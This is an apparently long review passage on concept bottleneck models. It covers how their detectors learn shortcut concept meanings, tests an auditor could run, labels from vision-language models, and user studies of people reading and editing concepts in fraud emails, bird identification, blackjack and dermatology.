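In one experiment, the training set excluded every pair with an even digit first and an odd digit second. A system can fit the remaining pairs by outputting 1 for odd digits and 0 for even ones, then subtracting the second value from the first. An odd digit followed by an even one gives 1 − 0 = 1, and two odd or two even digits give 0. The excluded pairs give 0 − 1 = −1, so the rule fails on all of them.

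The researchers trained a concept bottleneck model on this data, with and without true digits for each part:

| Detector trained on true digits? | Rule trained on true digits? | F1, familiar kinds of pair | F1, missing kind of pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| No | Yes | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Yes | No | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Labelling the digits, the usual remedy, solved less than half of the problem because the training data still allowed the wrong rule. Even the last system had not fully learned the intended rule. Its rule layer scored only 0.69, with wide variation between runs, when the researchers gave it the true digits of the missing pairs.

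The same happened when the data had no gaps. Two systems that learned their rules as tables from every kind of pair scored 0.94 and 0.99 for decisions but read only 20% to 22% of digits correctly. A detector would read about 20% correctly if it used one output for all even digits and another for all odd ones, because each output would be right for only one of the five digits it covered.

Bortolotti and colleagues also counted joint shortcuts in smaller versions of the task. With only a few digits, learning the rule multiplied the number of shortcuts by more than 1,700. Most of these differ only in how the rule treats digits that the detector never outputs. Without those, the number only doubled, though it grew 16-fold in the largest version they counted.

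They prove that a system must recover the intended meanings if it fits the training distribution perfectly and four conditions hold:

- The input always determines the true concepts.
- The true concepts always determine the decision.
- The rule layer never becomes more confident in a decision by splitting probability between concept values that lead to different decisions.
- No joint shortcut exists among systems that assign one definite output to each combination of concepts and one definite decision to each output.

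Concepts can count as "intended" even if their names are changed. For example, a detector may consistently output "1" for the digit 0 and "0" for the digit 1, as long as the rule swaps them back. A person can then match outputs to digits with a few labelled examples.

The conditions are hard to meet outside artificial tasks. For example, a photograph of a duck with its legs under water breaks the first one. The guarantee also requires a perfect fit, and a very good fit may not be enough. On digit addition, where no shortcut exists, one concept bottleneck model scored 0.98 for decisions and 0.99 for digits when trained with a small penalty that encouraged it to use all its outputs. Without the penalty, it still scored 0.98 for decisions, but only 0.74 for digits and 0.37 for the learned rule.

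### Which remedies narrow the choice

Marconato and colleagues give a formula for counting the mappings that fit every training example, and each remedy adds a requirement to it. The formula gives these counts for the odd-sum task when the rule is fixed:

| Extra requirement | Mappings that still fit |
|---|---|
| None | 19,531,250 |
| Also predict whether the product is odd | 9,765,625 |
| Match the labels for one of the ten digits | 1,953,125 |
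| Never give two digits the same output | 28,800 |
| Never give two digits the same output, and match the labels for one digit | 2,880 |
| Predict the full sum, or match the labels for all ten digits | 1 |

A second task removes shortcuts only if its rule depends on something the first task ignores. Predicting whether the product is odd or even rules out every mapping that reverses odd and even, because such a mapping would read two even digits as odd and predict an odd product. A mapping that swaps 3 and 7 is still possible, because both digits are odd.

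The number of mappings that fit also depends on the detector's design. If a network processes both images together rather than each digit separately, it can assign any of 50 output pairs to each of the 100 true pairs, so 50¹⁰⁰ mappings fit. Bortolotti and colleagues therefore had their models process each digit or object separately in all their experiments.

They then tried three remedies that need no concept labels. Reconstruction requires the system to redraw the image from its concepts and a separate description of style, which should stop it from merging different digits. Entropy maximisation rewards it for using all its outputs. Contrastive learning rewards it for producing similar outputs for altered copies of the same image and different outputs for different images.

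None of these, alone or combined, improved the quality of the concepts or the rule. Contrastive learning did stop the detector from merging digits, but the table shows that 28,800 mappings remain even if every digit has its own output. Concept labels were the only remedy that helped on every measure.

A few labels can be enough. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) agrees that reconstruction and entropy penalties work only in limited settings, and proposes comparing each input with a handful of labelled examples. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) uses one labelled image per digit to choose between mappings that lead to the same decisions. These methods assume that a new 7 looks more like the labelled 7 than like other digits. That is reasonable for handwriting but less so for pedestrians, whose appearance varies much more.

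If no labels are available, a detector can at least signal its uncertainty. *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (2026) argues that the detector should divide its probability equally among concepts that the data can't distinguish.

Ordinary training discourages the detector from staying uncertain between concepts when it predicts each one independently. Take a photograph of a pedestrian at a green light, where the correct decision is "stop". If the detector gives "pedestrian" and "red light" a probability of 0.5 each, the probability that at least one is present, and therefore of "stop", is only 0.75. Setting either concept's probability to 1 raises the probability of "stop" to 1, so training rewards full confidence in either concept, even though the light is green.

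One solution is to train several detectors that fit the decisions in different ways and average their outputs. In the odd-sum task with a learned rule, Bortolotti and colleagues found that this raised the concept score from 0.07 to 0.30. When the detectors disagree about a concept, users have reason not to trust it, but they still don't know which detector is right.

### Detectors trained on concept labels

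Concept labels specify which answer a detector should give, but not which part of the image it should use. Margeloiu and colleagues produced heat maps in which "leg color" didn't pick out the leg, a hint that bird detectors often use the wrong part. Later work examined this more directly.

*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024) defines a concept's local region as the part of the input that determines whether the concept is present, such as the legs for leg colour. A detector respects locality if nothing outside this region affects its output. The paper reports that detectors can fail this test even on datasets where using the rest of the input offers no advantage, so correlations in the data can't be the whole explanation. A network may respond to irrelevant features simply because nothing in its training discouraged it.

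Correlations between concepts make the problem worse and harder to notice. Suppose that in 950 of 1,000 bird photographs, either the bill and legs are both orange or neither is. A detector for orange legs that uses only the bill's colour is right 95% of the time, although it is wrong on all 50 exceptions.

A detector that infers a feature of the legs from the bill can even be more accurate than one that looks at the legs. Suppose the legs are visible in 80% of the photographs. A detector that looks only at legs gets those right and guesses on the rest. If half its guesses are right, its accuracy is 90%. Training for concept accuracy would favour the detector that looks at the bill if it is right more than 90% of the time.

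Context can make the final answer more accurate, since the surroundings help the detector when the legs are out of sight. But if the detector infers the leg colour from the species, the system can't then offer the leg colour as independent evidence for the species. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* lists the view that this use of context is an advantage as a misconception, because it doesn't clearly separate concepts from decisions.

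A model that only recognises species can still get every leg label right on the cleaned CUB data, because the labels contain no exceptions within a species. Testing whether a model detects the legs themselves requires labels for what is visible in each photograph.

Correlated concepts can also lead the symbolic layer to learn the wrong rule. Bortolotti and colleagues point out that if two concepts nearly always occur together, a learned rule can use either one, even when the detector identifies both correctly and for the right reasons. A rule might use the bill where an expert would use the legs, and it would then fail on a bird without the usual pairing of bill and legs.

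### Concepts from another set of images

Many recent systems keep an existing image network fixed and add a small layer that converts its activations (internal values) into concepts. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) studied such systems in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*. The training labels for the concept layer come either from a separate set of annotated images or from a vision-language model that labels the task's own images.

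A high score for the final decisions is little evidence that these concepts match their names. Tapli and colleagues showed in experiments with random strings that a final layer can use meaningless mixtures of activations if it has enough of them. Schmalwasser and colleagues explain why it may need fewer mixtures than there are activations.

Suppose a network's 512 activations all depend on two numbers, p and q. One random mixture of the activations might equal 3p + q and another p − q. If these mixtures equal 7 and 1, then p = 2 and q = 1, and anyone who knows how the activations depend on p and q can reconstruct all 512. In general, if the activations depend linearly on m numbers, m random mixtures are almost always enough to reconstruct them. Real activations follow such a pattern only roughly, so exact reconstruction is a simplified case.

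To test this, the researchers replaced the concepts fed to the final layer with random mixtures. On CIFAR-100 photographs, accuracy approached that of the original network as they added more mixtures. Systems with meaningful concept names were only slightly more accurate than systems with the same number of random mixtures. The pattern was similar on CUB.

They therefore tested the concepts directly on Elements, an artificial dataset of shapes with known colours and textures. The task was to sort images of single objects into 36 classes, so guessing would be right 2.8% of the time. They compared a final layer trained on the detected concepts with a fixed rule that would be correct if the concepts were:

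| Source of the concept training data | Concept accuracy on the task | Trained final layer | Fixed correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task images, true labels | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Images of several objects that all have the concept | 70% | 100% | 99% |
| Images in which at least one object has the concept | 89% | 100% | 85% |
| Abstract patterns | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| Task images, 25% random errors in the labels | 98% | 100% | 98% |
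| Task images, labels based on CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| Task images, labels based on DINOv3 | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Task images, labels from Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

The trained layer was almost perfect in every row because it could learn whatever encoding the detector used. The fixed rule relied on each concept matching its name.

The abstract patterns illustrate covariate shift, in which the meaning of a concept stays the same but the images look different. The detector recognised concepts such as "striped" in 98% of new abstract patterns, but concept accuracy fell to 77% on the task's objects. A developer who checked the detector only on images like those it was trained on would have missed the problem.

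Schmalwasser and colleagues propose a warning sign that doesn't require concept labels for the task. They train a simple classifier to tell the two collections of images apart from their activations, then compute

d ≈ 2(1 − 2ε),

where ε is the classifier's error rate. If the collections are indistinguishable, ε is 0.5 and d is 0. If the classifier never makes a mistake, d is 2. On Elements, d had a correlation of more than 0.9 with the actual loss of concept accuracy. The correlation was above 0.85 in a test with CUB and Broden, a collection of images with annotated parts and textures, although two collections allow only four pairings.

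The measure works better as a warning than as a guarantee. It comes from a theorem that bounds the concept error on the task by the error on the training images plus d/2 and some smaller terms. When d is 2, this bound is at least 1, so it rules out no error rate. A classifier might also separate the collections by a difference that doesn't affect the concept, such as background colour.

### Labels from vision-language models

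Labelling the task's own images avoids covariate shift, but the labels may be wrong. The kind of error matters as much as the number of errors, because systematic errors, unlike random ones, give the detector a pattern to learn. For example, if a vision-language model answers "boat" whenever an image contains water, the detector can learn from the activations to recognise water under the name "boat".

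Schmalwasser and colleagues express this through the slope of the true concept penalty at the point where training on the imperfect labels ends. The slope is proportional to the average of

(c̃ − c*) · f(x),

where c̃ is the supplied label, c* the true one and f(x) an activation. If the average is zero for every concept and activation, the wrong labels have done no harm. This happens when the labels are correct or when their errors are unrelated to the activations.

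Random errors in a quarter of the labels reduced concept accuracy by only 2 points, because most labels were still correct. With this error rate, 75 of 100 striped images are labelled "striped", as are 25 of 100 images without stripes. The best detector for these labels outputs 0.75 for striped images and 0.25 for the others, so a cut-off at 0.5 separates them correctly. The soft values are still distorted, so this kind of error isn't quite as harmless as the theory suggests.

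The vision-language models instead made systematic errors, which were significantly correlated with the activations for all three models on both Elements and CUB. Grounding DINO, which detects objects that match a written description, often failed to find the concepts on Elements. Schmalwasser and colleagues attribute this to the difference between the natural photographs it was trained on and plain shapes on a white background. Its concept accuracy was still 85%, probably because any one object lacks most of the concepts, so a detector that rarely reports a concept is usually right.

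Two of the paper's measures would have missed this failure. The first, the average correlation between a model's errors and the activations, ranks Grounding DINO first at 0.142, ahead of CLIP at 0.152 and DINOv3 at 0.155, even though Grounding DINO had the worst result under the fixed rule. The correlation doesn't depend on the number of errors, and the differences between the models are tiny. The second measure compares each learned concept's direction in activation space with the direction learned from true labels. It was close to zero for all three models, but also for the detector trained with random errors, which recognised 98% of the concepts.

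Debole and colleagues compared vision-language labels with expert annotations on CUB and two other datasets, Shapes3D and CelebA. Shapes3D contains computer-generated objects, and the task is to recognise a red pill. On CelebA, the system predicts a celebrity's recorded gender from features such as hair colour and glasses.

| Dataset | Source of concept labels | F1 for decisions | Concept score |
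|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D | True annotations | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Shapes3D | CLIP | 0.96 | 0.31 |
| Shapes3D | Grounding DINO | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| CelebA | Expert annotations | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| CelebA | CLIP | 0.99 | 0.41 |
| CelebA | Grounding DINO | 0.98 | 0.32 |
| CUB | Expert annotations | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| CUB | CLIP | 0.68 | 0.25 |
| CUB | Grounding DINO | 0.60 | 0.79 |

The concept score is a ROC-AUC, so random guessing would score 0.5. A score of 0.25, taken literally, would mean that the detector tends to rank images without the concept above images with it, so these scores are more useful for comparing models than as absolute measures. On CelebA, the systems that made the best decisions had the lowest concept scores.

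Grounding DINO did well on birds because its labels there were accurate. When it reported a concept, it was right 97% of the time, and it found 90% of the concepts that were present. These figures were 56% and 54% on CelebA, and 18% and 64% on Shapes3D. Debole and colleagues suggest that synthetic images are too unlike the model's training data, which is consistent with Grounding DINO's failure on Elements. Accurate labels on one dataset are therefore weak evidence that a labelling model will be accurate on another.

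If a concept isn't visible in a photograph, no labelling model can fix the problem. Debole and colleagues found "Loud, rasping voice" in the generated concept lists of two earlier bird classifiers, and a statement about the origin of a name in the list of a third. A detector that takes only photographs as input must base its values for these concepts on something else.

### Tests an auditor could run

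An auditor's choice of test depends on what is available. The cheapest ones need no concept labels, but they only show where to look.

| Test | What it needs | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count the mappings that fit | The rule and the concept combinations in the training data | Whether decisions alone can fix the meanings | Which mapping the detector learned |
| Compare the two sets of images | Activations from both | A risk that concepts won't transfer | Errors that both sets share |
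| Swap detectors between models | Several trained systems | Codes private to one model | A shortcut that all the detectors share |
| Check concepts on new images | Concept labels | How often the values are right | Use of the wrong evidence |
| Check only the exceptions | Labelled images in which concepts that usually occur together come apart | Reliance on a correlated concept | Correlations that nobody thought of |
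| Change the image outside the concept's region | A marked region for each concept | Reliance on the surroundings | Confusions within the region |
| Apply a fixed correct rule | A known rule | Concepts that work only with their own final layer | Shortcuts that the rule allows |
| Reuse the concepts in another task | A second rule and its correct decisions | Shortcuts that the first rule allowed | Confusions that neither task punishes |

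Testing a detector on a random sample is an inefficient way to find out whether it relies on a correlated concept. In the example of the bill and legs, 300 random photographs would contain about 15 exceptions, so the detector would score about 95% and might well pass. If the auditor tested it on 50 exceptions instead, it would score zero.

Changing part of an image tests cause and effect more directly than a heat map does. The auditor can replace the bill and check whether the value for leg colour changes, then recolour the legs and check whether it changes as it should. Crude edits can mislead because the detector may react to the edit itself. For example, a grey box over the bill creates a picture unlike anything in the training data.

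The fixed rule was informative on Elements because each class there corresponds to a particular combination of concepts. It would not help in the odd-sum task, where all 19,531,250 mappings pass. Reusing the same detector to add the digits would expose the shortcuts. For example, a detector that outputs only 0 and 1 can never produce a sum above 2.

A newer option measures the uncertainty of each concept value. *Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) replaces single values with sets of possible values. The method, COCOCO, uses labelled examples to find how low the detector's probability for the true value sometimes falls, and keeps every value above that level. It does the same for decisions, then removes concepts and decisions that contradict each other under the rule.

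Such sets could expose a shortcut by becoming very large. If a detector outputs only 0 and 1, it gives almost no probability to the true digit in most labelled examples. A set that contains the true digit 90% of the time would then have to include all ten digits. When the sum is odd, the rule can exclude half of the 100 possible pairs, but the auditor would still see 50 candidates where the original system showed one confident answer.

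This approach can require many labelled images. To give a 90% chance that the sets for all 112 concepts contain the true values, the simplest version divides the 10% error rate equally, allowing each concept about 0.09%. It then needs at least 1,119 labelled images per concept before it can exclude any value. COCOCO includes an alternative calculation that avoids this division. The 90% is also an average over images like the labelled ones, so it isn't guaranteed for an unusual bird or a new camera.

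## Do people understand and correct these systems better?

"More interpretable" can mean that people like a system's explanations, or that they can predict its output, notice its mistakes or make better decisions with its help. Researchers can measure liking with a questionnaire. To measure prediction, they show people an input and an explanation and ask what the system will output. Testing whether people notice mistakes requires cases the system gets wrong, and testing decisions requires a comparison group that works without the system.

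Success on one measure doesn't guarantee success on another. In *Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021), 231 people studied an AI agent's behaviour presented as a decision tree, a program or text. They predicted its actions better from the tree than from the text, but rated one version of the text as more useful. Those with little computing experience, though, predicted better from that text than from the tree. Similarly, the diving experts preferred a rule-based report, but this is little evidence of whether they would score dives better with it.

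### Classifying emails and sparrows with help

Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, ran two studies with 705 participants in total. In one, 363 people judged whether emails were fraudulent. In the other, 342 people classified sparrows as one of two species. Each participant classified ten items without being told the right answers. The concept bottleneck model was right on eight of the ten, so anyone who copied its labels would score 80%.

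Each model used a weighted sum of six concepts. The email concepts included "time pressure" and "reply request", and the bird concepts included "striped chest" and "white throat". Participants worked without the model, saw only its label, saw the label and the concepts, or saw both and could switch concepts on and off.

| Support | Emails | Sparrows | Sparrows the model got right | Sparrows the model got wrong |
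|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% | 74% | About 69% |
| Label only | 81% | 79% | 85% | About 55% |
| Label and concepts | 83% | 82% | 90% | About 50% |
| Label and editable concepts | 83% | 83% | 89% | 60% |

(The approximate figures in the last column follow from the other columns.)

Concepts gave no significant overall gain over the label alone in either study. In the sparrow study, both groups with concepts (82% and 83%) did significantly better than unaided participants, while the label-only group (79%) did not. This doesn't establish that concepts help more than the label alone, because the label-only group also did not differ significantly from the groups with concepts.

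The most encouraging result is that participants who saw the concepts as well as the label were right on 68% of the emails that the model got wrong, compared with 55% for those who saw only the label. Two in every ten emails were of this kind, so the 13-point gain is enough to account for the whole overall difference between 81% and 83%. But the gain was only just significant (p = 0.047), and the group with editable concepts, who saw the same information, did not differ significantly from the label-only group.

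The gain also didn't recur with sparrows. When the model misidentified a bird, people who saw the concepts did no better than people who saw only the label, and unaided participants appear to have done best. The differences from the unaided group weren't significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but they don't support the idea that seeing the concepts generally protects people from a wrong answer.

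Bogani and colleagues also excluded 130 people from the unaided sparrow group for failing an attention check, compared with 38, 19 and 9 from the groups with increasing support. If the remaining unaided participants were unusually careful, the study understates the value of support. The researchers assigned the last 151 recruits to whichever groups needed more people, but the results held among the first 400, whom they had assigned at random.

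### Who edits the concepts

About a third of the people who could edit concepts never did (36% for emails and 35% for sparrows). Those who did edit were fairly good at choosing which concepts to change. Across the whole group, including people who never edited, participants changed 33% of the bird concepts that the model got wrong and only 5% of those it got right. For emails, the figures were 22% and 9%. People who edited at least once still left about half of the wrong bird concepts uncorrected.

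Among people in this group who edited at least once, sparrow accuracy was 86%, significantly higher than the label-only group's 79%. On birds that the model got wrong, it was 65%. However, excluding people who never edited undoes the random assignment, so those who remained may have been more motivated. Bogani and colleagues argue that motivation can't be the full explanation because the same exclusion brought no comparable improvement with emails. Their supplement weakens this argument a little because it shows a smaller improvement with emails too. The exclusion raised the editing group's odds of a correct answer from 1.65 to 2.04 times those of unaided participants with emails, and from 1.98 to 2.69 times with sparrows.

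Comparing items gives better evidence. Participants were right on 88% of the birds for which they changed a concept and 79% of the others, and the difference remained after accounting for differences in skill between participants. For emails, they were right on 82% of those for which they changed a concept and 83% of the others.

Bogani and colleagues suggest that editing helped with sparrows because the task was unfamiliar and the concepts were easy to see. Two of the researchers, labelling the concepts independently, agreed on 90% of the bird labels but only 74% of the email labels. Another possible explanation is that correcting concepts could fix more of the sparrow model's errors. With the true concepts, its test accuracy rose from 81.4% to 100%, so a careful editor could fix every mistake. The email model's accuracy rose only from 92.3% to about 93%, which implies that most of its errors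 came from what the six concepts left out.

The interface was also less transparent than it looked, because the model used soft values but participants saw only whether each concept was on or off. The instructions warned that the same set of boxes could lead to different labels, since the strength of each detection also mattered. A participant who agreed with a weak detection could not strengthen it.

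Interaction didn't significantly increase overall trust in the model among the groups with AI support. On one question, whether the system could outperform a novice, people who had edited concepts gave lower ratings than people who saw only labels. Lower trust may be a reasonable response to seeing a detector's mistakes, but it can also go too far. In an exploratory analysis of the sparrow study, people who could see wrong concepts but not change them seemed more inclined to reject a correct label, though the effect was small and uncertain.

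### Blackjack players and dermatologists

*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) tested 104 blackjack players, mostly university staff and students. A concept bottleneck model detected concepts from the cards, such as the total of the player's hand, and recommended a move. Half of the players used a model that was right 98.9% of the time, and the other half used one that was right 81.3%.

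When the players saw the concepts, their accuracy rose from 84.6% to 91.0% with the better model and from 78.1% to 81.4% with the weaker one. The effect was significant in a one-tailed test (p = 0.042) but would not have met the usual 0.05 threshold in a two-tailed test. Copying the better model every time would also have been a good strategy for the players who had it.

Other groups had a slider for each concept, and 23 of their 52 players used the sliders. With the weaker model and no heat maps, players who used them scored 84.3% and those who didn't scored 75.7%. With the better model, players who used them scored slightly lower than the others. This fits the idea that sliders help when there are errors to fix, but these groups were tiny and using the sliders had no significant effect overall.

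Players who edited also agreed with the model more often, and Furby and colleagues warn that this can become over-trust. However, in discussing trust, they mistakenly compare the players' rate of agreement with 99.8% and 96.4%, which are the models' accuracies on concepts. Players agreed with the weaker model 74.6% of the time, which is about 7 points from its actual accuracy, not the 22 points that this comparison suggests.

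Their second study involved 12 doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology. Each looked at ten photographs and chose between melanoma and seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. The model was right on seven of the ten, and the participants averaged 78.3% accuracy when using it. No group worked without the model, so the study can't show whether it helped or hindered them. The reported totals imply that participants were wrong on about half of the cases the model got wrong and about a tenth of those it got right. The model may have misled them, or the same photographs may have been hard for both.

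Seven of the doctors made 93 edits, of which 14 changed the model's diagnosis. The edits generally made the concept values more accurate without making the diagnoses more accurate. Koh and colleagues got better results when a program supplied the true values. Furby and colleagues suggest that the doctors and the model relied on different concepts. Leakage could produce the same pattern, but they didn't measure it. About half of the edits were experiments to see how the model would react, so not all of them should count as attempted corrections.

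The doctors agreed with the model 82% of the time when they made no edits, but with its original answer only 66% of the time when they did. Furby and colleagues interpret this as a sign that doctors who didn't edit trusted the model too much. But doctors probably edit when they already disagree, which would produce the same difference.

### How many concepts people can handle

The sparrow and email models had only six concepts because earlier research had found that long lists overwhelm people. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) showed 125 people photographs of scenes and asked them to mark which concepts were present. A weighted sum then turned their marks into scores for four possible answers.

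| Explanation | Concepts in the photo that people recognised | Median time per photo | Correct predictions of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 seconds | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 seconds | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 seconds | 63.6% |
| Example images, no concepts | – | 11.6 seconds | 60.0% |

The researchers chose photographs for which the true concepts gave the model's answer, so people who marked every concept correctly would have predicted the model perfectly. The shortfall of about 35 points therefore came from mistakes in recognising concepts. Increasing the number of concepts from 8 to 32 made people much slower but hardly changed their predictions.

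When Ramaswamy and colleagues asked people to choose between simpler explanations and ones that matched the model more often, 82% chose explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts and 6% chose ones with 64. The researchers recommend a limit of 32 concepts. The recognition results would justify a lower limit when people have to check every concept.

The standard bird model has 112 concepts, far more than either limit. A designer can show just the concepts with the largest effect, but then the reader doesn't see the full calculation.

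### Long rules and deep trees

Those studies used weighted sums or small neural networks to make the decision. For rules, the best-controlled evidence comes from *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019). The rules described the food preferences and medical treatments of imaginary aliens, so nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Participants had to work out a recommendation from the rules, check a suggested one, or say whether changing a fact would affect whether the suggestion was correct.

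The experiments varied the number and length of the rules, how often terms recurred, and how many new concepts the rules defined. For example, one line might define "stormy" as "windy and raining", and later rules would then use "stormy". New concepts affected performance more than repeated terms did, and the pattern was similar for food and medicine. In *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), almost every kind of added complexity slowed people down, but extra lines and new concepts had much larger effects than repetition. People also seemed to prefer one complicated line to several simple ones that each defined a new concept.

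That is a potential problem for hybrid systems, which depend on named intermediate concepts. However, the aliens' concepts were new to everyone, whereas a radiologist already knows what a bone spur is. Lage and colleagues cite Schmid and colleagues (2016), who found that recognisable intermediate concepts sometimes made logical rules faster to use. A concept list that suits specialists may therefore be hard for patients or the public to use.

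The best layout also seems to depend on the task. In an experiment by Huysmans and colleagues (2011), described in *Explainable Predictive Process Monitoring* (2022), 51 non-experts made classifications using decision tables, trees and rules. According to Lage and colleagues, people preferred the tables and were more accurate with them in that credit-scoring task, while an earlier study found that people preferred trees to tables in games.

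The evidence on tree depth is less direct. *Improving the Validity of Decision Trees as Explanations* (2023) compared trees limited to 4 levels with trees allowed up to 20. The deeper trees were less accurate, and their explanations were well above a suggested human limit of five to nine conditions. The study measured the trees' accuracy but did not test how well people understood them. Even a very small tree can put people off. In *EUCA* (2021), a study of explanations for ordinary users, several participants thought a two-level tree with two features didn't belong on the first screen. One wanted the tree to mark "my own position", which would be easy because each case follows only one path.

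### When people rewrite the tree

*Editable XAI* (Chen, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people understand a decision tree better if they can change it. A neural network made decisions about income, house prices and heart disease, and a tree with at most four levels imitated it, matching about 97% of its decisions on average. The 43 participants, recruited through a university, predicted the network's decisions. The inputs were four or five ready-made columns, such as age and cholesterol, so no detector was involved.

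All participants first read a guideline for each task. The original network had learned from different data, so it often disagreed with the guideline. One group could only read the network's tree. The others could write their own rules, which the system converted into a new network, and one of these groups could also ask the system to improve the rules. With a tree in view, participants predicted the AI's decisions correctly at these rates:

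| Task | Read only | Edit | Edit with automatic improvements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 77.1% | 87.5% | 91.9% |
| House prices | 61.9% | 89.6% | 87.6% |
| Heart disease | 74.4% | 92.8% | 93.9% |

The editors did much better than the readers, but they were predicting a system built from their own rules, while the readers had to predict one that contradicted what they had just learned. Much of the difference could therefore come from the editors remembering their own rules and agreeing with them. A fairer test would ask both groups to predict the same finished system.

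For house prices, the readers correctly predicted 61.6% of decisions before they saw the tree and 61.9% with it in front of them, although following its branches should have given them nearly all the answers. One reader objected that extra bedrooms shouldn't lower a price, and others looked for attributes that kept recurring. People may rely on their own expectations even when they could follow the rule exactly.

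Editing lowered accuracy on the original data from 78.9% in the read-only group to 59.8% with manual editing and 69.9% with automatic improvements. On data that followed the guideline, it raised accuracy from 49.5% to 71.4% and 75.7%, respectively. The edits were therefore corrections only if the guideline was right. The automatic improvements also cut average editing time from 7.2 minutes to 3.4.

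### Comparisons with explained end-to-end networks

The case for a hybrid is stronger if it helps people more than an explained end-to-end network does. Bogani and colleagues didn't test this, because their label-only group used the same concept bottleneck model with its concepts hidden. Participants who saw the concepts did 2 to 4 points better, a difference that was not statistically significant. An end-to-end network that was a few points more accurate could cancel out that gain.

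*Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports a more direct comparison. People used a decision tree, a list of rules and a neural network to help them make decisions. They were faster with the tree and the list, and rated both as more usable and interpretable than the network. But the comparison with the network is weak because people had to work through the network itself, while a real product would show its answer with a heat map or similar cases.

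Ramaswamy and colleagues did include similar cases. Their concept explanations helped people predict the model's output only 3 to 5 points better than example images did, and took longer to use. But both explained the same end-to-end network, so the study compared explanation formats rather than testing a hybrid. In Furby and colleagues' study, dermatologists given heat maps as well as concepts scored 81.7%, against 75.0% for those given concepts alone, but with six people in each group the difference wasn't significant.

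### What carries over to professionals

Clinicians are the only professionals whose decisions these experiments measured, and the evidence on them is limited. Besides the 12 dermatology specialists, *Explainable Deep Image Classifiers for Skin Lesion Diagnosis* (2021) tested 156 people, some of them medical experts, with a neural network that explained its answers through example images. The experts' confidence averaged 78% on the first five questions, fell to 56% when the system gave wrong advice, and recovered only to 64% afterwards. A visible concept error might have a similar effect, or it might help a doctor see that the problem is confined to one feature, but none of these studies compared the two.

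More explanation can also make clinicians too trusting. Lage and colleagues cite a study by Bussone and colleagues (2015) in which very detailed explanations from clinical software increased both trust and over-reliance, while short or missing ones reduced both. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021) describes another study in which interpretability didn't improve clinicians' accuracy or stop them from following bad advice. These results aren't specific to symbolic layers, but they are reasons not to assume that doctors will catch an error just because it is on the screen. Furby and colleagues' doctors also lacked the patient's history, which would normally help them notice a wrong diagnosis.

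The email study is the closest match to content moderation. It suggests that vague concepts such as "operational tone" will be hard to check, and that correcting concepts won't help much if the list leaves out what matters. For example, the emails lacked senders' addresses, which are often the best clue to fraud. Half of the emails were fraudulent, while a moderator may see hundreds of harmless posts for each violation and have to keep checking for hours. SemTree's reviewers showed that people can find and repair faulty answers one at a time, but they were maintaining the system, not testing whether it made moderation faster or better.

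Participants in Ramaswamy and colleagues' study needed 17 seconds to check eight concepts, far longer than a diving judge has to settle on a mark. Experts would be quicker, but correcting nine elements of a dive during a competition still seems unrealistic. A breakdown of the dive by element would be more useful for reviews, training or appeals, when a judge has time to compare each element with the video. To test whether it improves the marks, researchers would need judges to score the same dives with and without it, including some for which the system had measured an element wrongly.
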